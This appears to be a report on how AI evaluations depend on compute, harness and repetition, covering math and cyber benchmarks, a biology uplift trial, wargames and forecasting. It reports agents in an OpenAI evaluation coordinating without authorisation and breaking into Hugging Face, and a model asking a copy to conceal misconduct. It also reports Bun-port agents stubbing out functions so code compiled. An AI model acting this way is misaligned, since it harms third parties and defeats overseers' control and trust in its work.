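Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark fixes the problems, budget and software in advance. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on the questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time. The software lets the model delegate work to subagents, keep a persistent memory and maintain a to-do list.

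GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none with the same harness, so the harness alone can't explain Astra's success. In an earlier test on other conjectures, adding subagents and memory to a basic agent did not change its accuracy. The benchmark combines long reasoning with persistent context, but it provides no evidence that persistent context contributed much.

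Epoch also ran further attempts with larger budgets and varying agent setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution | Working time |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47–271 | 5–19 hours |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154–249 | 8–17 hours |
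| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Astra solved two of these every time, so repetition wasn't necessary for them. Repetition may have mattered for conjectures 548 and 571, although the attempts also differed in budget and setup. Epoch tried 56 of the other 63 conjectures two to five times each, for a total of 172 attempts, and got no solutions. Two to five attempts can all fail even on a problem that the model solves a third of the time.

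The result for conjecture 1 also depended on the budget limit. The harness at first calculated Astra's costs using another model's lower prices, so attempts meant to stop at $300 ran to about $550. Astra solved conjecture 1 in one of these attempts for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left the solution out of the score because it had exceeded the $300 limit.

The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all attempts at over $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five solutions. Reporting only the $47 spent on the cheapest solution would leave out nearly all of this spending.

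The score may understate the model's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. An OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite without proving.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October. Many of the solutions were in OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. The 3% score therefore measures one model's performance at $300 per problem, and is weak evidence of the most that an AI company can achieve.

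### A software port in eleven days

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes converting 535,496 lines of code in 11 days with about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

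Before the copies started, Sumner spent about three hours discussing the translation with Claude, which wrote the conclusions into a guide. A second file recorded how the program should manage the memory for each piece of data. The copies read both files, so decisions lasted beyond any one context window.

In each workflow, one copy of the model wrote code, two others reviewed it for faults and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw the proposed change but not the writer's reasoning, which should have made them less likely to repeat the writer's mistakes. Most of the parallel work was on different parts of the program, so it was not parallel sampling.

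The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation itself took about two days and that none of it worked at first. Most of the remaining time went on repairs. The copies worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, then ran Bun's existing tests, which contain over a million checks and work with either language. In the two days after the first complete run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Few projects have such thorough tests, and even fewer have a working original to copy.

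Sumner intervened often. Within minutes, copies were interfering with one another's unsaved work, and he had to restrict the commands they could use. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, they replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. He spent most of the 11 days watching the output and changing the instructions when something went wrong. One person could supervise work on this scale, but the run doesn't show that the agents could have finished without him.

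The finished version passed every test on all six platforms, but it introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team later fixed. Willison (2026) found signs of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that people were already using it.

The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the same work, but nobody tested that estimate. The estimate also doesn't mean that Claude has a time horizon of three working years. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them at once. Translating 1,448 files is partly that kind of task, though fixing the faults between them is harder to divide. Sumner's article covers one successful project, so it doesn't show how often similar projects would fail.

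### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have worked in isolation, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 agents joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July.

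Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them more than to steal the answers.

The incident shows that hundreds of agents can coordinate over several days even when their developer intends them to work alone. METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had already mentioned smaller incidents at OpenAI in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. But one incident can't establish how often a large group of agents would behave this way. OpenAI supplied the evaluation and the computing power for all 1,200 agents, and an outside group trying to measure the frequency would have to pay for both itself.

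The coverage formula doesn't apply to the 1,200 runs because the agents shared findings through messages on a shared board, which also gave them a form of persistent context. An evaluator who treated the runs as separate samples could badly misjudge what a single agent can do alone and miss what the group can do together.

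## Security evaluations at increasing compute budgets

Security evaluations test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a weapon. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the think tank CSIS, frames the question as what a particular actor could accomplish with a model, or what the model could accomplish by itself. The answer depends partly on the actor's budget, so a criminal with $50 and an intelligence agency may get very different results from the same model.

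Most evaluations still report a single score, which depends on how many tokens the evaluator allowed, how many attempts the model had and which harness it used. The ARC-AGI-3 tests showed that the harness can change the score substantially. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has studied the effect of the token limit in the most detail.

### How to read a compute curve

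To draw a compute curve, an evaluator lets each attempt run up to a high token limit and records when it first succeeds. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study, calculate the score at a budget of t tokens as:

S(t) = attempts that succeeded within t tokens / all attempts

An attempt that succeeds after 12 million tokens counts as a failure at a budget of 10 million and a success at 20 million. One set of long runs therefore gives a score for every smaller budget. The budget includes both the tokens the model reads and those it writes, so the history that an agent resends with every call counts each time.

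METR (2026) cautions that a score from early in a long run may differ from the score in a separate short run. An agent told it has a week may plan differently from one told it has a day. The early score can therefore understate what the model would achieve if it were told it had only a small budget.

If the curve flattens early, one score at a reasonable budget is enough. If it is still rising at the limit, the score is only a lower bound, and the evaluator also needs the slope. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope over the last doubling of tokens:

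slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log<sub>10</sub> 2

The slope is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a curve counts as having reached a plateau if its slope is below 1. This is a strict standard. AISI's narrow cyber set had 71 tasks with five attempts each, so each success adds 0.28 points. Two successes in the second half of the budget are enough for a curve to count as still rising, even though doubling the budget added only 0.56 points.

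### One model at 1 million and 50 million tokens

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* warns that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it past a safety threshold. In an invented example with a similar curve, an evaluator gives a model 20 hard tasks, with five attempts at each, and requires extra safeguards if at least 20% of attempts succeed. Tokens cost 20 cents per million, and for simplicity every attempt uses its whole budget.

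| Tokens per attempt | Successes in 100 attempts | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 2 | $0.20 | $10 |
| 2 million | 7 | $0.40 | $6 |
| 4 million | 12 | $0.80 | $7 |
| 8 million | 17 | $1.60 | $9 |
| 16 million | 22 | $3.20 | $15 |
| 32 million | 27 | $6.40 | $24 |
| 50 million | 30 | $10.00 | $33 |

The model crosses the threshold at about 12 million tokens and is well past it at 50 million, so an evaluator who stops at 1 million would miss this and judge the model safe. Each doubling of the token budget adds 5 successes, or about 17 percentage points per tenfold increase. Even the 30% success rate is a lower bound.

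An attacker could also divide 50 million tokens into 50 attempts of 1 million each. If the model had a 2% chance of solving each task per attempt, coverage would reach 64%, twice the success rate of one long attempt. But if both successes at 1 million tokens came from a single easy task, 50 short attempts might solve only that task, for coverage of 5%. The average score is 2% in both cases, so the evaluator needs the results for each task to distinguish them.

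Irregular, an AI security testing company that worked with AISI on the study, proposes reporting the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI suggests using the budget where this cost is lowest to avoid overspending. In the example, that budget is 2 million tokens, at which the model would still appear safe. Minimizing the cost per success suits an attacker who can choose among many easy targets, but one who needs to get into a particular hard target may be willing to pay much more.

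### Attacks on two simulated networks

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne et al., 2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range represents a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete, and the other represents an industrial control system and takes seven. Both require the agent to combine different skills over a long sequence of actions.

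Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase improved it by a similar amount. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no plateau. Operators needed no particular technical skill to use the larger budget.

The best single run completed 22 of the corporate network's 32 steps. The researchers estimate that an expert would need about six hours for those 22 steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, so the step count makes the model look closer to finishing than it was. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run completed more than three.

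Those results were soon out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the corporate range in six of ten attempts and the industrial range in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate range in three of ten. Both models could therefore complete the whole corporate attack, but the results don't establish that Mythos Preview was better at it, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

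AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the corporate range with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluation that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no completed attacks. The paper now puts the expert's time on the range at about 20 hours.

Later data also qualify the finding that there was no plateau. McFadyen and colleagues tested five models on the corporate range with up to 100 million tokens, and two of them levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, did so at a low level, and Mythos Preview, the newest, did so at a high level with little left to gain. A larger budget in the same harness would probably not have made up for Sonnet 4.5 being a weaker model.

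Both ranges are easier than a real operation because the networks are small and undefended, and the agent starts with access to them. Nobody notices a failed attempt, blocks an account or disconnects a machine. A defender could make long runs less useful, since an agent that uses 50 million tokens has more chances to set off an alarm. AISI says it is developing ranges with active defences.

### Narrow cyber tasks and the 2.5-million-token limit

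In each of AISI's narrower tasks, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI tested models released by the end of November 2025 on some of these tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular ran its own tasks with up to 1,000 turns. Both organisations used a form of compaction.

About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose above 10 million tokens. That is about six tasks if the subset was close to the full 71. Newer models gained more than older ones from the larger budgets, although all of them used the same type of harness. AISI says it can't tell how much of the gain came from the harness and how much from the model, and that it made too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely.

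To track progress over time, AISI uses a much lower limit of 2.5 million tokens, because with no limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. At the 80% success rate AISI uses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

Raising the token limit changes both the horizon and its apparent growth. Increasing it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to four hours. The estimate for the leading models rose from about two hours to 14, but in May the longest task in the suite took experts only 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably extrapolated.

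For models released over the previous year, the growth trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at the lower token limit. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the higher limit and 67 to 91 days at the lower one. A government that planned around the trend at the lower limit could underestimate how quickly well-funded attackers were gaining capability.

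The low limit has this effect because longer tasks usually need more tokens. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. The number of tokens grew as a power of that time, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. AISI also writes that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These figures are inconsistent with the exponent, since even an exponent of 1 would mean that the hour-long task takes 60 times as many tokens as the one-minute task, not about 1,000 times. The finding that longer tasks need more tokens is better supported than the exact amounts.

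The relationship between token budget and success also changes as models improve. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them within the limit, and the sixth after AISI removed the limit.

### Better models or larger budgets

Testing old and new models at the same token budget separates the effect of the model from that of the budget. On the corporate range at 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from August 2024 averaged 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 averaged 9.8. The average rose almost sixfold in eighteen months of development, whereas a tenfold larger budget raised it by at most 59%. With that full gain, Opus 4.6 would average 15.6 steps.

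GPT-4o is a chat model and Opus 4.6 is a reasoning model, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training because much else about the models also changed over those 18 months. The comparison is still evidence against the idea that recent progress in cyber operations comes mostly from using more compute with equally capable models.

McFadyen and colleagues looked at what had improved by comparing models from different generations task by task. They distinguish three quantities:

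- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of five attempts, which excludes most lucky successes.
- Reliability is how often the model succeeds on the tasks within its reach.
- Efficiency is how few output tokens it needs to solve them.

Newer models solved more tasks (greater reach) on all six benchmarks in this analysis, solved them more consistently (greater reliability) on five, and used significantly fewer tokens on four. On the cyber tasks, they improved on all three measures, and the gains in reach and reliability were concentrated on the harder tasks. Despite these average gains, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

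Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a low limit understates a newer model's capability by more. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, which concerns rules based on training compute, likewise finds that models with the same inference budget differ widely in performance.

### Where more tokens help less

To test whether the cyber results apply elsewhere, McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on software, mathematics, medical and expert-knowledge questions. Models could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and an attempt counted as a success if any answer was right. In half the attempts, the software showed the model whether each answer was correct.

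The next table shows how much the average score rose between the usual published limit and the study's higher one. The last column shows the effect of dividing the full budget among ten shorter attempts instead of using it for one long attempt. Both gains are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Usual limit | Higher limit | Gain from higher limit | Gain from ten attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
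| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

The software scores rose little, partly because evaluators already allow large budgets for these tests. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the software tests when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The gain on FrontierMath is uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems.

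The gains from ten attempts assume that the best one is always picked. HealthBench's gain also depends on the scoring, which counted a medical answer as a success if it scored above the median of all attempts. A model whose answers vary in quality will often exceed that median at least once in ten tries. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long one.

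AISI's explanation for these differences is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an exploit. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model give more answers within an attempt added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each was right and 9.3 without it. An attacker usually gets this kind of feedback because an attack either gains access or fails, but a strategic planner rarely does.

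Defensive work may also benefit less from larger budgets. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared an offensive benchmark with one in which agents investigate an attack, applying lower budgets retrospectively to completed runs. Success on the offensive benchmark rose with dollars and tokens. On the defensive one, extra spending brought no meaningful improvement, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score at a relatively low cost. Because there was only one benchmark of each kind, the difference could come from the particular tests rather than from offence and defence in general.

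Long runs can also use tokens inefficiently. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens using Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of producing the better result. Picking the best of ten times as many independent attempts gives exactly that lead, because the larger group is ten times as likely to contain the best attempt. All four systems kept improving with larger budgets, but each tenfold increase added less at the largest budgets. Past a certain length, starting a new session therefore improves results more than continuing the old one. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should split the budget across several long runs.

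### The cost of a thorough evaluation

A single long cyber evaluation run is cheap. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular's runs mostly cost from under $1 to about $20, though a few approached $100. Criminal groups and governments can easily afford these sums.

Repeated runs make these evaluations expensive. Five runs on each of 71 tasks, at $10 a run, would cost about $3,600 for one model in one harness. But five runs can miss a rare success. If the model solves a task 5% of the time, the evaluator needs 45 runs for a 90% chance of seeing at least one success. Running every task 45 times would cost about $32,000, and the evaluator would have to repeat this for each new version of the model.

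AISI hopes to predict performance at high budgets from runs at low budgets. It is also trying to define a minimum informative budget, beyond which the number of tasks a model can solve stops rising. But extrapolation is risky because performance can rise steadily with budget and then level off, as Sonnet 4.5's did on the corporate range.

### What developers disclose about their own tests

Outsiders can interpret a developer's safety tests only if they know how many attempts and how large a budget the model had. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared what seven developers disclosed in 2025. Only Anthropic and OpenAI reported parallel attempts. A later edition, the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), covers nine developers and summarises their system cards, which report their tests of new models.

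The table follows the institute's summaries. Consensus@32 means a majority vote among 32 answers.

| Developer | Parallel attempts in 2025 | Cyber tests in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pass@30 for cyber, pass@5 for one biology test | Claude Opus 4.7: pass@10 on one benchmark, pass@1 on another, five trials per case on a third |
| OpenAI | Pass@12 for cyber, often pass@1 for self-improvement, consensus@32 for some biology questions | GPT-5.5: pass@12 from 16 runs, pass@1 over three runs, 16 trials on network scenarios |
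| Google DeepMind | None mentioned | Gemini 3.1 Pro: with and without Deep Think; no number of attempts listed |
| Meta | None mentioned | Muse Spark: an agent with tools; no number of attempts listed |
| xAI | No tests reported | Grok 4.1: scores on two benchmarks; no number of attempts listed |
| DeepSeek | No tests reported | V4: none mentioned |
| Zhipu AI, now Z.ai | No tests reported | GLM-5: one public benchmark score, not part of a risk assessment |

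For the other two developers in the 2026 edition, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, the institute lists no cyber tests.

The number of attempts can greatly change a score. Suppose a model solves a task in one of 16 runs. Its pass@1 is 6%, but its pass@12 is 75%, because 12 runs drawn at random from the 16 have a 75% chance of including the successful one. Pass@12 is a better guide to what a persistent attacker could do, while pass@1 is a better guide to what happens on a single try. One company's pass@12 therefore can't be meaningfully compared with another's pass@1.

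Effort settings also differ. Anthropic ran cyber tests of Opus 4.7 with thinking turned off and effort at its default, though the model could call a separate tool to reason between steps. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on cyber tests with Deep Think than without it, so the mode that uses the most compute isn't always the most capable.

The institute's summary of cyber tests includes only two token limits, 50 million and 100 million, both from AISI's outside testing of GPT-5.5. It omits the limits for the developers' own tests, so a reader can't plot those results against compute or tell whether a higher budget would have changed the safety decision.

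### From model scores to what people can do

Even a well-measured model score doesn't show how much the model would help a person. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured that help in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five laboratory tasks without human guidance. The models included reasoning models such as o3, with their safety classifiers switched off.

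On the main outcome, four people (5.2%) in the group with language models completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The models produced no detectable benefit on this measure, despite their strong scores on biology benchmarks.

The trial had too few successes to rule out a benefit from the models. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without the models and 40% with them, but the actual rates were much lower. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When the researchers pooled the results across tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. These analyses suggest a modest benefit, but the researchers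 added them afterwards.

Several things may explain the gap between benchmarks and the laboratory. Novices often can't recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question, and the models frequently gave wrong details on one of the harder tasks. Written advice is also a poor way to teach manual skills, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The participants also used very little compute compared with the cyber tests. The heaviest user consumed 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks, less than AISI's low limit for a single attempt. Heavier use didn't predict success on the task the researchers analysed. But no participant had an agent working on a problem for tens of millions of tokens, so the result applies to people consulting mid-2025 chat assistants, not to the reasoning systems of late 2026.

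In an earlier study by RAND, an American research organisation, people worked on hacking challenges for up to eight hours with help from August 2025 chatbots, and the help made no statistically significant difference. In RAND's follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The operators gave simple instructions that needed no real cyber knowledge and intervened only when a process hung.

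Both the models and the harness had changed, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. In at least one case, an agent also saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target. Still, in the first study a person had to understand the advice and act on it, while in the second the agent carried out the attack itself. In a biology laboratory, a novice still has to do the physical work, so the same jump is less likely there unless machines take over that work.

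RAND's challenges, like AISI's ranges, had no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future evaluations need people who can detect and respond to attacks. Such tests would be much more expensive, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill as well as on the model.

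## Crisis simulations and forecasting tests

Researchers test strategic reasoning less directly than cyberattacks, where a program can check whether an attack on a test network worked. They have no way to check whether a strategy would have won a war that never happened, so some have models play out an invented crisis against each other, and others ask models for the probabilities of real events and wait to see what happens.

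### A nuclear crisis in 21 games

One crisis simulation drew alarming headlines in early 2026. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

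Every turn had three phases. First, the model reflected in writing on the crisis, the opponent's credibility and its own skill at forecasting. Next, it predicted the opponent's move and stated its confidence. Then it chose a public signal, which declared its intention, and a private action, which could differ from the signal. The software passed the text of each phase to the next, and the model had to explain how its action fitted its forecast. Both sides moved at once, so neither saw the other's action before choosing.

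The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne ranked on a scale the models couldn't see. Complete surrender was −95, a return to pre-crisis positions 0, a limited nuclear strike 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. After each turn, the side with the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points ended the game. Actions at nuclear levels carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that moved them one to three steps up the scale. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was accidental.

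Between turns, the software gave each model its opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns, although elsewhere the paper states that both sides saw the complete history. The software also kept a list of major betrayals, which faded by about 15% a turn. In King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, a popular account of the study, Payne writes that the models remembered especially well when an opponent had shocked them. This memory came from the software, which Payne had designed to retain such shocks.

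### Deception, escalation and unused concessions

Claude's actions matched its signals 72% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Gemini. At low levels of escalation, 84% of Claude's actions matched, but between 200 and 500 on the scale, 70% went further than it had announced. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. Claude's opponents failed to adapt even though they had a record of its behaviour.

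The evidence for deception depends on when each side saw the other's signals, and the paper describes the timing in two ways. One passage treats signals as communication within the turn, while another says each side saw the other's signal only on the following turn, along with the action. If the second description is right, a signal could only build or damage the sender's reputation, because it arrived too late to mislead the opponent about the move it accompanied.

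At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose lesser nuclear actions and the accident rule escalated them to all-out war, although some of the paper's footnotes describe these as choices too. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

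No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 45 choices, or 6.9%.

The rules may explain much of this. Conceding almost always meant losing territory, which decided who won. Mutual destruction required both sides to launch an all-out attack on the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win. Some of the scenarios also encouraged escalation. In the one where Gemini chose all-out war, the model was told that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". But the rules and instructions didn't determine everything. Claude opened the same scenario by offering to return to pre-crisis positions, and GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without either side doing more than hint that it might use nuclear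 weapons.

In Payne's simulations, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline, in which it was much more willing to escalate. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's training discourages escalation only up to a point. But Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes. And if deadlines made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 6% of the time.

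### No version without reasoning or memory

Payne doesn't describe a condition with the models' reasoning or memory turned off, and doesn't report a reasoning-effort setting. Every game used the same three phases and gave the models a history. The study therefore can't show whether reasoning or memory made the models better or more aggressive strategists. A chat model could also have written the reflections and forecasts, because the software explicitly prompted for them.

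The paper offers some indirect evidence that the written reasoning influenced the decisions. Claude forecast its opponents' moves most accurately, with an average error of 85 points on the scale, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. It also won the most games against other models, eight of 12, compared with six for GPT-5.2 and four for Gemini, but differences that small could easily be chance. Payne also doesn't compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move.

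Other games suggest that the reasoning had little effect. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then continued as before. In one game with a deadline, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might conceal preparations for a strategic strike, but it still predicted only a threat. The strike happened that turn because of the accident rule.

A controlled version would replay the same scenarios without the reflection and forecast, and again with the history left blank. It would need far more than 21 games, because each condition needs enough games to measure a difference.

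Earlier wargames can't fill this gap. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several chat models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. That year, Lamparth and colleagues compared chat models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The players first recommended rules of engagement and then a response. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

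These studies show that models escalated in wargames before reasoning models existed. Comparing them with Payne's study can't show whether reasoning has made this better or worse, because Payne used different models, actions, rules and scenarios, and many more turns. Payne's study also had no human players, so its 95% rate of nuclear use can't be compared with a human rate from the same games.

### What a simulated war is evidence of

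The strongest criticism of these simulations comes from Panda and Reddie (2026), who argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that treating games between models as wargames is a category error. Wargames are used to study how people judge and decide under pressure, and the discussion afterwards, in which players explain their choices, is an essential part of them. Games between models instead produce data about models, in what Panda and Reddie call "highly stylized environments".

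They also find the escalation unsurprising. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, and the doubts that officials express in private rarely appear in the training data.

This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the three models behaved very differently despite presumably being trained on much of the same literature. Payne's own hypothesis is that the later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers, made GPT-5.2 more restrained. Panda and Reddie misreport this hypothesis as an explanation of why models escalate.

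Panda and Reddie's main objection is convincing when such games are used to predict what human leaders would do. It is weaker when they are used to study how a model would behave as an adviser, because the evaluator then needs data about models. The evaluator would still have to test the model in the role it would really have, with human superiors and realistic consequences. Panda and Reddie would use models to write scenarios, suggest an adversary's responses and analyse the records of games between people.

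In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay defends simulation as a way to explore many possible crises. He criticises the King's College games as too abstract and uses more concrete scenarios, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. He gives a model doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, has it weigh escalation against restraint, and repeats the simulation hundreds of times under varying conditions. He aims to find which paths lead to nuclear use, and does not claim to predict which one a real crisis would take.

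In Keay's simulations, nuclear weapons tend to be used when one side is about to lose a regional war, well before its survival is at stake. Their use usually stays limited, and most wars end in a stalemate, a pause or bargaining. These results are calmer than Payne's, which suggests that outcomes depend heavily on how the simulation is designed.

Keay says that exercises with human players led him to similar conclusions. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he built insights from such exercises into the simulations. The article also gives no figures. If 70 of 100 runs ended in stalemate, that would measure how often this model produces a stalemate from these materials, and a thousand more runs would only make that estimate more precise. Repeated simulation is therefore most useful for finding possibilities that planners had overlooked and can then examine by other means.

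### How to score a forecast

Researchers can check forecasts of real events against outcomes that neither they nor the model control. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that two countries will sign a ceasefire by June. The score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if they sign and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if they don't.

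A lower score is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters also score better when they report their uncertainty honestly. If a type of event happens 80% of the time, a forecaster who says 80% averages 0.16, while one who says 100% averages 0.20.

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty, and lower is better. Half its yes-or-no questions come from data series, such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the best model on the benchmark in October 2025, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081. A forecaster who always gave the eventual outcome a 68% chance would score about 0.10, and one who always gave it 72% would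 score about 0.08.

In July 2026, the institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters. Parity here means that the two are statistically indistinguishable, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). A small difference between them could still exist undetected.

### Bots against professional forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares people with bots, each made up of one or more models in a forecasting harness. In its main comparison, a team of the ten best bots competes with a team of ten professional forecasters, called Pros. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability. If the Pros gave 80% to something that happened, the bots would score about −1.25 for giving it 79% and −20 for giving it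 65.5%.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
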